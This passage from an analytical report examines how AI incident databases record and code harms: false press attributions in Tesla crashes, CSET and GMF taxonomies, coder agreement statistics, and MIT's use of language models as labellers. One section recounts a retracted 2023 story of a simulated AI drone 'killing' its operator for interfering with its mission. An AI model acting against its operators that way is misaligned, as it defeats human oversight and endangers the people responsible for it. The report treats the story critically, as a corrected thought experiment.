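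The number of reports measures how much attention an event received, and in this case the false detail attracted much of that attention. KPRC 2 wrote that the accident had made national headlines because officials said no one was driving. If the police had said at once that a drunk driver had hit a tree, the crash would probably have remained local news, and nobody would have submitted it to AIID.

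Errors of this kind don't cancel out, because a story that wrongly mentions AI can enter an AI incident database, while one that wrongly leaves it out usually cannot. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 fatal crashes, 10 involve a driver-assistance system, and the first reports identify all 10 correctly. If reporters also wrongly blame such a system for 1% of the other 990, they add about 10 false cases. About half the cases in the database would then be false, although the press had described 99% of all the crashes correctly. In reality, reporters also miss crashes in which such a system was on, which lowers the count. Still, a small error rate in the press can become a large one in a database of rare events.

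### Katy, 2026

A similar crash happened in the same county five years later. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the car's self-driving software was on. The Next Web stated this as fact in its headline, *A Tesla on Autopilot plowed into a Texas home*.

The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) gave preliminary findings on 15 July. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Tesla system that still requires a driver's attention, and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator pedal all the way down. The car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. Unlike in Spring, the software had been in use, so its role is harder to dismiss. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the driver told police he had passed out. The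 NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and a coder could reasonably wait for that finding before deciding whether this was an AI incident.

The two databases handled the first story differently. Editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID) wrote *Incident 1552* within days, from a single New York Times article. Its title attributes the claim to the driver, who "reportedly said" the system was engaged, and its description includes a Tesla executive's statement that the driver had overridden it. The title will stay accurate whatever the NTSB decides, because it records what the driver reportedly said.

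AIM's entry on the crash, the OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Kills Woman in Texas Home* (2026), includes a machine-written explanation that describes the death as "directly linked to the vehicle operating under Autopilot". That sentence was still there on 25 November, more than four months after the NTSB's findings. AIM may also have counted the crash twice. A second entry from ten days later, the OECD's *Tesla AI-Driven Vehicle Crashes Spark Safety Concerns in the US* (2026), covers two fatal Tesla accidents, one in California and one in Texas, and the Texas accident is probably the Katy crash.

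### A drone attack that never happened

People died in Spring and Katy, whatever role the software played, but a 2023 story described an event that never happened. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone had "killed" its operator for interfering with its mission. The society published a summary of the talk, and news outlets around the world repeated it.

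The Air Force denied running any such simulation. On 2 June the society added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a hypothetical "thought experiment", according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. By then some versions of the story had become more dramatic. The headline of TweakTown's *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise* presented the death as real, although the article described a simulation. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* kept the claim in its headline and put the denial in the text.

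A coder who relied on TweakTown's headline would record one death, while one who read Hamilton's original account would record no actual harm and perhaps a hazard. After the correction, there is no incident to code, because even the date and place are those of a conference talk. The many articles were again only as reliable as their one source, this time a speaker who seemed authoritative.

The correction came within days because the Air Force knew whether it had run the simulation and had a reason to deny it. The people who know the facts often have no such reason. The OECD's *AI-Enabled Iranian Drone Strike Kills US Soldiers in Kuwait* (2026) covers an attack on 1 March 2026 that killed at least four American soldiers. In AIM's summary, the drone was "likely using AI for navigation and targeting". The explanation of the label drops the "likely" and calls the drone an AI system, which makes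 the attack an AI incident. The deaths are well established, but the drone's use of AI is an assumption that a reader can't check from the entry, and Iran is unlikely to publish the drone's software.

### Alleged harm in the totals

AIID's definition of an incident covers alleged harm, which answers much of this criticism. An entry can be correct as a record of an allegation even if the allegation is false. The rule is also practical. The NTSB took nearly 22 months to publish its final report on Spring, and most AI incidents never get an official investigation. If AIID waited for official findings, it would add entries slowly and leave out most incidents.

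The reply works for a reader who opens the entry and notices the qualifications. In Incident 337, the description includes the word "reportedly", and the line that names Tesla begins with "Alleged". But the title has no qualification, and the AI Incident Database's *William Varner* page, which collects the incidents involving the car's owner, lists the crash under "Incidents Harmed By". The risk label has no field for doubt, so a chart of incidents by domain counts the crash under human-computer interaction just as it would a confirmed case.

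A chart can keep the qualification if its author labels the bars "alleged incidents" and treats them as allegations. It then supports statements about what people accused AI systems of, such as "reporters linked Tesla's software to more fatal crashes this year", but not the statement that the software was involved in more fatal crashes. That would require estimating how many allegations are false and whether the share differs between categories or years. If 10% of crash allegations and 30% of drone allegations were false, even the relative sizes of the two bars would be wrong.

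Databases could add a dated status to each entry, such as unresolved, confirmed or refuted, with a link to the official finding. An editor would have needed to check the Spring crash three times, in May 2021 for Autopilot, in October for the empty seat, and in February 2023 for cruise control. Deleting refuted incidents would introduce a new bias, because investigators examine some kinds of incident much more often than others. Fatal car crashes would disappear from the totals as the NTSB cleared the software, while equally doubtful claims about chatbots would remain because nobody had investigated them. Showing the three groups side by side would avoid this, although in most categories nearly every incident would be unresolved.

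## People coding AI incidents: the Georgetown harm taxonomy and 1,331 incidents involving children

Even when a news story is accurate, coders can disagree about what counts as harm and what caused it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, tried to settle many of these questions in advance. Its researchers wrote a first taxonomy in 2021 and used it to label 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID). They then wrote the more detailed AI Harm Taxonomy, which CSET applied to nearly 300 AIID incidents between June 2022 and June 2024. CSET has since stopped, but MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to label incidents, still takes ten of its 13 kinds of harm from CSET's taxonomy.

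### Tangible and intangible harm

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes the framework behind the second taxonomy. An incident counts as AI harm only if an AI system's behaviour led directly to actual or possible harm to a person, organisation, place or thing. In 2017, a driverless metro train in Delhi ran into a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but the crash does not count as AI harm because the AI played no part in it. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. That crash counts as AI harm because the car's model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians, so the car recognised the victim late.

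This definition changes how sectors compare. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page gives counts for all the incidents CSET annotated and for only those that meet the definition. Of all the annotated incidents, 16 involved law enforcement and 15 involved education. Of those that meet the definition, 14 involved law enforcement, more than twice the 6 that involved education.

The taxonomy defines harm as tangible if an outsider could observe and verify it, like a broken arm, a wrecked car or lost income. Any physical injury counts, even scraped skin. Intangible harm can't be observed directly, although its causes and effects sometimes can. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a child who watches a violent video. A bystander might see tears, but the child could be distressed without crying, and nobody could verify the distress afterwards. The taxonomy records three kinds of intangible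 harm: harmful content such as misinformation or hate speech, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic such as race, and violations of rights or democratic norms. It has no category for psychological harm or loss of privacy, which Hoffmann and Frase leave to future editions.

CSET also separates actual harm from potential harm. For example, low sun might prevent a self-driving car from detecting a red light. CSET calls this a harm event if the car hits a pedestrian and a near miss if the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second. If the junction is empty, CSET calls the failure an issue, because it could injure someone another day.

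The annotators used these levels only for tangible harm. They found that AIID's reports often lacked the detail to show whether an intangible harm had occurred or was only possible, and that the two were hard to tell apart in any case. CSET's totals for discrimination or misinformation therefore include both actual and potential harm without distinguishing them.

### Two annotators, a review and a spot check

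Under the taxonomy, annotators answer a series of narrow questions and use the answers to choose an overall harm level. The first eight questions cover the setting, such as whether the system could affect physical objects and whether the incident was a test. Later questions cover whether tangible harm occurred, whether the system was AI, whether its behaviour clearly led to the harm, and whether someone could in principle identify the victim. The usual answers are "yes", "no" and "maybe". If two annotators choose different harm levels, their earlier answers show whether they disagree about the harm, the technology or the link between them.

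Two annotators classified each incident independently. Their labels then went through peer review, and CSET checked a random selection before publication. Disagreements between the annotators reveal ambiguous cases, and the reviewer can catch departures from the guide. The random check could also be used to estimate how many mistakes remained, but CSET doesn't appear to have published an estimate.

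The published definitions contain at least one mistake. On the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, one question is whether developers tested the system in operational conditions (close to real use). The definition gives "yes" as the answer for tests in controlled conditions, then gives "no" for the same tests a few sentences later. This looks like a copying error, and the annotators may have worked from a correct version. Anyone who reuses the published definition would have to guess which answer was intended.

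*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that repeatedly revising the definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between CSET's annotators but did not remove it. The paper attributes some of the remaining variation to the annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. It gives no figures for the reduction, so its size is unknown.

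Hoffmann and Frase report that annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about whether intangible harm had occurred. In one incident, a Scottish football club used an AI camera that kept following the referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would say this disappointed the fans, while others would say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. CSET could write a rule that settles the question for its own annotators, but another organisation could reasonably write the opposite rule.

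The AI Incident Database publishes the labels of individual CSET annotators as separate taxonomies. The *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page, for example, has the same questions as Annotator 1's. Nobody appears to have published a kappa or an alpha for these labels, although it would be easy to calculate one by matching the incidents that two annotators share and comparing their answers to each question. The measured agreement could be too high if the annotators corrected their answers after the peer review, so a researcher would first have to find out when the annotators saved their answers.

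### One scandal and four editing problems

Annotators label whatever AIID's editors have defined as an incident, and incidents can be hard to define. Paeth and colleagues describe four recurring problems: unclear timing, repeated harms, harm to society, and missing facts. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involves all four.

The Dutch tax authority used a model to predict which families were claiming childcare benefits fraudulently, and wrongly accused thousands of families. Journalists exposed the practice in 2018. Hoffmann and Frase use the case to show how tangible and intangible harm can occur together. The authority stopped benefit payments and pushed households into debt, which is tangible harm. Because the model used second nationality as a risk factor, the authority also disproportionately accused immigrant families, which is intangible harm.

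Nobody can say when the incident started or ended. Paeth and colleagues note that it is unclear when the faulty components entered the decision process. The end is also unclear because the authorities took many of the children into foster care, and the harm to those families continued long after the accusations. Hoffmann and Frase cite the AIID entry with the date 1 September 2018, but the false accusations had almost certainly begun earlier. A chart by year therefore shows one incident in 2018 and none in the earlier years when families were losing their benefits. Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to date an ongoing episode by its first documented harm, not by the filing date of a later lawsuit. This makes the dates more consistent, but a single date still can't show how long the harm lasted.

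The editors must also decide whether the thousands of families wrongly accused in the Dutch scandal are one incident or thousands. The same question arises when a carmaker's software is involved in several similar crashes, or a chatbot gives many users the same kind of false answer. AIID editors can record a separate event as a "variant" when the same system causes similar harm in a similar way. But they can do this only if the sources describe the events separately, which they often don't. One AIID entry covers a US investigation into more than a dozen fatal accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, because the available reports did not distinguish the crashes. AIID also has one entry each for the Dutch scandal and the misdirected Scottish football camera, so a count of incidents gives them equal weight.

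Harm to society is harder still to record, because there may be no individual victim. In AIID's Incident 348, YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues say the harm is clear only to someone who regards political polarisation as harmful in itself, though they wrote in 2024 that AIID chose to include such cases. The October 2026 guide is narrower, since Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file a statistical pattern without identifiable events as an issue. The new rule could reduce the number of societal harms in the database even if such harms became more common. The Dutch case is easier to include because the families are identifiable, although the harm went beyond them and led the government to resign.

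The last problem is that some facts are missing. The public may never learn how a model works, and the company may not know everything if it kept no logs or a customer changed the system. Causation is especially hard to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the AI. Paeth and colleagues write that the Dutch authority accused the families "in part" because of the algorithm. To estimate how large that part was, a coder would need to know which families officials would have accused anyway. The model's scores and the officials' notes might help, but a coder can't work this out from a newspaper article. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect some information to be missing even if the law requires companies to report incidents.

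### Known and potential causes

One way to handle missing facts is to label the uncertainty, as *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) does in its Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy. The taxonomy covers what an AI system was for, how it worked, and which technical fault led to the harm.

An annotator starts with the goal, such as translation, because news stories nearly always mention it. The annotator then checks which methods were involved in earlier incidents with the same goal, and uses this and expert knowledge to infer the likely method, perhaps a transformer neural network. Finally, the annotator uses the goal, the method and the earlier incidents to infer likely causes, such as unrepresentative training data. Each label comes with a passage from a news report and a comment explaining the reasoning, and is marked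 "known" if the annotator is nearly certain of it or "potential" if it is a plausible inference.

Pittaras and McGregor first tried the system on 41 incidents. They marked 48.68% of the labels as known and 51.32% as potential. Incidents averaged 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 causes, or about 304 labels in total, 148 of them known. If all of the roughly 49 goal labels were known, only about 39% of the method and cause labels were known. A bar chart of causes that ignores the known and potential marks would therefore present many inferences as facts.

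The marks improve on the risk label for the Texas crash in the previous section, which had no field for doubt. Annotators can also upgrade or downgrade a cause when new evidence appears. The use of earlier incidents is a weakness, because an annotator who sees a wrong guess about one translation failure may repeat it. Annotators who consult the same earlier cases will probably agree more often, but because they share a source, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

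GMF also covers only technical faults. A deepfake tool that does what a scammer wants has no fault to record, so annotators have to leave such cases out or stretch the categories. When Paeth and colleagues wrote their paper, 188 AIID incidents had GMF labels and 214 had labels from CSET's second taxonomy.

### 1,331 incidents involving children

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (October 2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which someone under 18 was harmed or could plausibly have been. They took 1,143 of these (86%) from the OECD's monitor (AIM), 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. AIM is the only one of the three databases that no editor curates.

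The researchers gave each incident one code for harm to the child, one for harm to the wider public, and one for the failure most directly involved, called the failure mode. For example, a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers coded a loss of rights and freedoms for the student, an erosion of due process for the public, and a reliability failure. The school also had no step in which a person confirmed the alarm before the police responded. The researchers mention this in their account of the case, but it doesn't appear in the counts because each incident has only one failure mode.

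Two members of the research team coded the incidents independently and then discussed every disagreement until they reached a joint answer. They calculated their agreement before the discussion on a random sample of 150 incidents:

| Label | Agreement | Estimated disagreements in 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm category | alpha 0.73 | about 30 |
| Failure mode | alpha 0.67 | about 41 |
| Worst-case flag | kappa 0.58 | not enough information |

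The last column is a rough estimate to make the coefficients easier to interpret. If the sample had the same mix of failure modes as the whole dataset, two people labelling at random in those proportions would disagree about 82% of the time. An alpha of 0.67 would then mean the coders disagreed 33% as often, or about 27% of the time.

By Krippendorff's thresholds, the harm codes support tentative conclusions and the failure modes barely do. Jiao and colleagues therefore call every finding that depends on failure modes provisional. Another random sample of 150 could easily have given an alpha 0.05 higher or lower.

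### Where the coders disagreed

The coders had most trouble with two pairs of failure modes. One pair was "violation of contextual norms", which covers AI that breaches expectations about what is safe or suitable for children, and "governance noncompliance", which covers breaches of rules. Some cases clearly fit only one. Snap's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, which the researchers coded as a breach of norms. Amazon kept children's voice recordings after parents asked it to delete them, which the researchers cite as noncompliance. But laws on children's safety often codify the same expectations, so many incidents could fit both.

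The other pair was "improper use" and "malicious use". The difference depends on what the user intended, and a news story may not say.

These disagreements affect some of the study's findings more than others. Violation of contextual norms is the largest failure mode, with 398 incidents, and governance noncompliance has 227. If 86 incidents moved from the first to the second, their order would reverse. The coders first chose different failure modes for an estimated 360 incidents (27% of the dataset), and 86 is less than a quarter of those. The ranking would be wrong only if the coders had resolved their disagreements quite one-sidedly, but the published figures don't rule this out.

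The study's main finding is more reliable than its individual failure-mode codes. Jiao and colleagues group the failure modes into four families and conclude that the harm occurs mostly alongside problems of deployment, governance and misuse (1,076 incidents) and less often alongside technical failures of the model (196). The failure modes in each disputed pair belong to the same family, so these disagreements don't change the family totals. As with aviation's HFACS codes, coders probably agree more on the families than on the categories within them, although the study gives no alpha for the families.

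Model failures could be rare in the dataset partly because reporters can't see them, a problem that better agreement among coders would not correct. The coders had to choose the failure closest to the harm, and companies seldom publish technical details. A story about a chatbot and a teenager can describe the product's friendly manner and the lack of an age check, but not how the company trained the model.

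The harm categories also overlap. The study gives Amazon's Alexa suggesting that a child touch an electrical outlet as an example of psychological harm, and an AI toy telling a child to do something dangerous, such as touching electrical components, as an example of physical harm. Exposure to toxic content appears under psychological harm 62 times and under harm to dignity and identity 17 times. These are the study's two largest categories, with 409 and 475 incidents, so moving 34 incidents from the larger to the smaller would reverse their order.

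The study gives no agreement figures for the more specific types of harm, such as sexualisation (316 cases), which covers creating sexual images of minors, and sexual exploitation (131 cases), which covers distributing or selling them. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, students made fake nude images of classmates and shared them in messaging groups. The researchers coded this as sexualisation, but another coder could have chosen exploitation because the students also distributed the images. So the combined total of 447 is safer to use than either number alone.

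### What discussion can repair

Jiao and colleagues call the joint decisions "consensus coding". Like the hospital pharmacists' discussions, it can catch careless mistakes. It also helps coders treat similar incidents alike, if they remember or write down how they decided the earlier ones. The final labels are therefore probably better than either coder's first attempt.

It is unknown how much better the published labels are, because the alphas describe the labels before discussion and no alpha exists for the final ones. Calculating one would require a second pair of coders to label the same 150 incidents with the same codebook, discuss their labels, and compare the final set with the first pair's. The two sets could well differ, as the joint answers of the 30 military teams in the HFACS study did.

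Discussion also can't supply facts that the article lacks. If the article doesn't mention what the user intended, two coders can still agree on "malicious use", but they are then following a convention. This does little damage if they split such cases evenly between categories, but if they always choose the same one, they turn random disagreement into a consistent bias that isn't visible in the final dataset.

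The coders were also members of the research team. People who helped develop a codebook know what its categories are meant to cover, including things they never wrote down, so an outsider would probably agree with them less often than they agree with each other. The 150-incident test therefore measures how consistently this team applied its categories, and other researchers who want to use the codebook should run their own test.

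### Imagining the worst case

Coders often can't tell from an article whether anyone came to harm. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded such cases according to the worst-case scenario. In one story, a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down. The article did not establish whether this was the wrong decision, so the coders assumed that it was and that the user suffered significant harm.

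Li and colleagues coded 499 incidents from AIID and AIAAIC. They left out AIM because no person reviews its entries and its definition of an incident is broader. Two of the researchers trained on a random 10% of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and settled all disagreements by discussion. The methods section includes no agreement statistic, so readers have less evidence that the coding is reliable than Jiao and colleagues provide for a similar procedure.

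A worst-case rule suits some purposes, such as a safety team's list of things that could go wrong, where including a doubtful case is better than missing a real one. The rule may also improve reliability, because every coder handles missing facts the same way. But when coders always assume the worst, their errors can only overstate harm, whereas coders who guess will sometimes overstate it and sometimes understate it.

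CSET's first taxonomy gives an idea of how large the effect could be. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, annotators found that 41 of 100 incidents had caused harm and 15 were near misses, and they could not tell for the other 44. The reported rate of harm would therefore be 41% if a study counted only established harm and 85% if it also counted every unclear case, even with the same articles and no disagreement among the coders.

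Jiao and colleagues handle this better in principle. When a report doesn't confirm the harm, their coders add a worst-case flag, so an analyst could count the flagged cases separately, although the study's own harm totals combine flagged and unflagged incidents. The coders did not agree very well about when to use the flag (kappa 0.58). Kappa also depends on how common the flag is, which the study doesn't report, so 0.58 could reflect a few disagreements about a rare flag or many about a common one.

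The two studies also differ in how many labels they allow. Li and colleagues recorded up to two harms per incident (the most severe, if there were more) and every contributing failure mode. Jiao and colleagues recorded only one failure mode, the most direct cause. A failure mode that often contributes to harm but is seldom the most direct cause will therefore look more common in the first study than in the second. The studies' percentages would not be comparable even if the coders had made no errors.

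### Do coders agree more on what happened than on why?

The aviation studies suggested that people coding from news stories should agree more on what happened than on why. The study of incidents involving children seems to support this, with an alpha of 0.73 for harm and 0.67 for failure modes. But the difference is only 0.06, about 11 incidents in the sample of 150, and could be due to sampling error.

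The 100 incidents in CSET's first taxonomy give a more complicated picture. Annotators could mark most questions as unclear, and they did so at very different rates:

| Question | Marked unclear, of 100 incidents |
|---|---|
| Did anyone die? | 0 |
| How severe was the harm? | 16 |
| What kind of failure in the AI system caused it? | 22 |
| Was it deliberate or an accident? | 24 |
| Did harm occur, or was it a near miss? | 44 |

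An "unclear" answer shows that an annotator thought the articles gave too little information. By this measure, the cause was easier to determine than whether any harm had occurred. These answers don't measure disagreement, since two annotators can both find a question unclear.

The questions about cause and deaths look easy partly because of their answer options. The taxonomy has only three kinds of cause, all very broad. "Specification", for example, means that the system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator wanted. That is true of many stories about AI going wrong, so an annotator can often choose it without knowing anything about the software. On the question about deaths, annotators had to answer "false" if there was no evidence that anyone had died, so even a story that didn't mention deaths got a definite answer.

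A small test of a taxonomy for AI security incidents, such as attacks that corrupt a model or steal its data, also counts against the simple claim. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026) had three coauthors tag five incidents and measured their agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags that coders share by the number of different tags they used. If one coder chooses A, B and C and another chooses B, C and D, they share two of four tags and score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71.

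This 0.71 is not comparable with the alpha of 0.73 for children's harm, because the Jaccard index does not correct for chance. Five incidents are also too few for a reliable average. The coders' largest disagreement, over how to classify the harm, matters more here. Bieringer and colleagues explain that two of the three coders had much less background in that subject and conclude that coders need guidelines. The coders also disagreed about whether an incident could affect other AI systems, which they probably could not determine from any article.

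The evidence suggests that coders agree more when the article states the answer or an outsider could check it than when they have to infer it. Deaths can be stated or checked, as can the goals in the GMF taxonomy, which describe what a system was for. But coders have to infer the answers to many questions about what happened, including whether a football fan suffered distress, how severe a false accusation was, and whether a fake image harmed a child's dignity or mental health. This problem is especially large for children. Jiao and colleagues point out that every account in their dataset comes from a third party such as a journalist, a litigant or a regulator, so the coders never had a child's own description of the harm.

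Some causes also take more judgment to code than others. A coder can record a court's finding that a lawyer filed invented citations from a chatbot, but if a teenager becomes dependent on a chatbot, the coder has to weigh the chatbot's design, the lack of supervision and the teenager's circumstances.

CSET's individual annotator labels would allow a direct test of the distinction between stated and inferred answers. The labels include numbers of deaths and injuries, yes-or-no answers about discrimination and rights violations, and a judgment of whether the technology clearly led to the outcome. A researcher could calculate agreement on each question, using the same incidents and annotators throughout. If the distinction is right, agreement should be highest for deaths, and agreement about rights violations should be no better than agreement about the technology's role.

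## Language models as coders: the MIT AI Incident Tracker

CSET's annotators spent two years labelling nearly 300 incidents by hand. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label the whole AI Incident Database (AIID), which held 1,600 incidents according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page. If the researchers change a definition, they can rerun the model on every incident, which would be impractical with human coders.

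### How the tracker labels an incident

The tracker grew out of the tool Simon Mylius built in early 2025, and the company Arcola AI now runs the software. In the version Mylius described that April, one of Anthropic's Claude models processed each incident in two steps. It first read the reports in the AIID entry, summarised the incident, listed the harms and chose the risk labels. It then rated how severe the listed harms were. The model also wrote a short justification for every label, which helps people find out why a label is wrong.

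The labels belong to five taxonomies:

| Taxonomy | What the coder decides |
|---|---|
| Domain | which of seven broad risks the incident involves, such as misinformation |
| Subdomain | which of 24 narrower risks it involves |
| Causal | whether a person or the AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system's release |
| EU AI Act risk level | whether the risk is minimal, limited, high or unacceptable under the EU's AI law, which prohibits systems in the last group |
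| Harm severity | how severe each type of harm was |

Mylius's early spot checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a person's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. The scale probably ran from 0 to 10 at the time. In June, the AI Incident Tracker (2025) relabelled every incident on a scale from 1 to 5, on which a two-point error is much more serious. The current scale, on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* page, runs from negligible to catastrophic for each of 13 types of harm. The negligible rating also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type.

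### Ten incidents, two reviewers, eight models

In June 2026, MIT published a pilot study that compared language models with people. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents, one from each of the seven domains and another from each of the three most common domains. They followed the same instructions as the tracker's model and could not use outside information. They labelled the incidents independently, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a label for each rating.

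The researchers then tested eight models on the same incidents. Four came from Anthropic: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4 (which the tracker was using), Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The others were OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

The human baseline was the reviewers' agreement with one another before the discussion. Their quadratically weighted kappa was 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for EU AI Act risk level. MIT attributes the disagreement to incomplete reports, differences in the reviewers' experience, and taxonomies that require judgment.

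With the original instructions, every model comfortably beat the human baseline on the causal taxonomy. Most were close to it on domain, and the models that fell below it on subdomain did so by about one incident. Several models, including Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, met or beat the baseline on severity.

The models did much worse on EU AI Act risk level. Four of them (Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B) had negative kappas, meaning they agreed with the consensus less than expected by chance. Across all the models and instructions, 43% of the errors were too high and 57% were too low, so the models weren't simply too strict or too lenient.

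The researchers therefore revised the prompt. They asked Opus 4.6 to read the models' explanations of their risk levels, especially those that differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications. They tested each one separately and then all five together. With all five clarifications in the prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every one of the five taxonomies.

They also ran each model three times on the same incidents to measure its self-consistency, or how often it gave the same rating all three times. Opus 4.6 had the highest average, 94%, and Haiku 4.5 the lowest, 69%. The safety professionals in Ergai's aviation study repeated their choices 78% of the time after two weeks, though they used different categories and coded only twice.

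When a model's self-consistency is low, its other scores depend partly on chance. Haiku 4.5 was among the three models that beat the severity baseline most clearly, but it might have done worse on another run. A highly self-consistent model such as Opus 4.6 can still be inaccurate, because if it misreads a definition, it will probably make the same mistake on every similar incident.

### Do the models match experts?

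MIT concludes that labelling incidents with language models has "comparable accuracy to the human baseline" and is a viable way to scale up the tracker. The pilot is weak evidence for this, partly because the comparison favours the models. The researchers compared the models with the reviewers' consensus, but compared the reviewers with each other.

Suppose two reviewers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, make their mistakes independently, and always reach the right answer after discussion. Before discussion, they agree 68% of the time, because both are right in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). A model that matches their consensus 68% of the time meets this human baseline, yet it makes 32 mistakes in 100 questions while each reviewer makes 20. A fairer test would compare the model with each reviewer's independent labels.

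The baseline for severity is also low. Its kappa of 0.31 is far below 0.67, Krippendorff's threshold for tentative conclusions, so a model could beat the baseline and still be too unreliable for most uses. Kappa may be low partly because most incidents cause no harm of most types. Many of the reviewers' 100 severity ratings (ten types of harm for each of ten incidents) were probably the lowest possible, and agreement on a very common rating raises kappa only slightly.

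Other researchers already use these ratings. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) used 30 severity ratings for each of 1,498 incidents from the tracker's data of 10 June 2026. They compared types of harm using inequality indices, which are high when a few incidents account for most of the severity. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms scored highest, and they suggest these may deserve a closer look when people set priorities. They acknowledge that severity data are often noisy and treat the ratings as ordered categories instead of exact measurements, which is sensible but doesn't correct ratings that are wrong.

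Ten incidents are too few to show that a model matches an expert. On domain, subdomain and EU AI Act risk level, one different label changes the agreement rate by ten percentage points. If a model matches the consensus on seven of the ten incidents, the 95% confidence interval for its true agreement rate runs from about 40% to 89%. There are more severity ratings, but they also come from only ten incidents.

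The sample also overrepresents two categories, "human-computer interaction" and "socioeconomic and environmental harms". Together they account for two of the ten incidents, but only 66 of the 1,498 (4%) in the data that Giudici and colleagues used. A model's average score on the sample could therefore differ from its average across the database, even with many more incidents chosen in the same way.

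The result for the revised prompt is weaker still, because the researchers tested the prompt on the same incidents they had used to write it. Suppose six prompts each lead a model to the consensus label 60% of the time. Each prompt has a 17% chance of scoring at least eight out of ten, and if their results were independent, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of the six did so. Prompts tested on the same ten incidents aren't independent, so the real chance is lower, but choosing the best one still tends to exaggerate how good it is. The clarifications may also fit these ten incidents better than others, since they came from the models' disagreements with the reviewers on them.

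The MIT researchers acknowledge much of this. They treat differences of one or two incidents as noise and say that more incidents and reviewers would make the results more precise. They also suggest that a model could score each domain's relevance to an incident instead of choosing one domain. They plan a larger study and will set aside some human-labelled incidents to check the revised prompt.

The larger study doesn't appear to have come out by December 2026. The tracker's front page says that "a systematic validation study has not yet been completed". Other pages by the MIT AI Risk Initiative say that the model's classifications match expert consensus about as well as two experts' classifications match each other, and mention a forthcoming article.

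### Two other comparisons with people

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* includes a larger test, on how companies, courts and others responded to incidents. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, first extracted the responses reported in 9,705 articles, one for each database entry. It then assigned up to five of 32 categories, such as "incident investigation", to each of 6,893 entries. Two people labelled 300 of these entries without seeing the model's labels or each other's.

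The Jaccard index, pooled across the 300 entries, was 0.66 between the two people, and 0.76 and 0.81 between the model and each person. The two people chose exactly the same set of labels for 27% of the entries. The model's set matched one person's exactly for 48% of the entries and the other's for 55%.

This comparison is fairer than MIT's because the researchers compared the model and the people in the same way. But the people saw only the model's list of responses, not the articles, so they couldn't have noticed if the model had missed a product recall or invented an apology. The researchers checked that step separately with another model, Claude Opus 5.5, which compared 375 extracted statements with their articles and judged 87% of them faithful. Most of the others had dropped the article's hedging or attribution, so an allegation could be stated as fact before anyone labelled it. Neither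 the people nor GPT-5-mini had the category definitions, so the test mainly shows that they understood the category names in similar ways.

Agreement was much lower for some categories. For "conflict of interest protections", the kappa between the two people was only 0.17. One of them used the label for three entries and the other for eight, with one entry in common. They still agreed on 97% of the 300 entries, because neither used the label for 290 of them. The model's kappa for this label was 0.21 with the first person and 0.85 with the second, so a researcher who had hired only one of them could have found the model's agreement with people to be low or high, depending on which person it was.

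Mengesha and colleagues also compared human coders with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model. Both decided whether incidents matched a precisely worded question. For a question about injuries involving self-driving vehicles, the average kappa was 0.56 between people and 0.69 between the model and a person. For a question about chatbots, the averages were 0.68 and 0.81.

The model did worse on one part of the task, deciding whether an incident involved the harmful event in the self-driving question. The average kappa there was 0.80 between people but 0.51 between the model and a person. Mengesha and colleagues call the test a sanity check because it had only three or four human raters per question and a single run of one model. They also suspect that one rater may have seen the model's labels, since that rater and the model agreed perfectly on the chatbot question.

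The two studies make it more plausible that a good model labels incidents about as consistently as a person does, at least for common categories with clear names. They didn't test the tracker's severity scale or its EU AI Act labels, where the pilot's evidence is weakest.

### How coding errors change a published share

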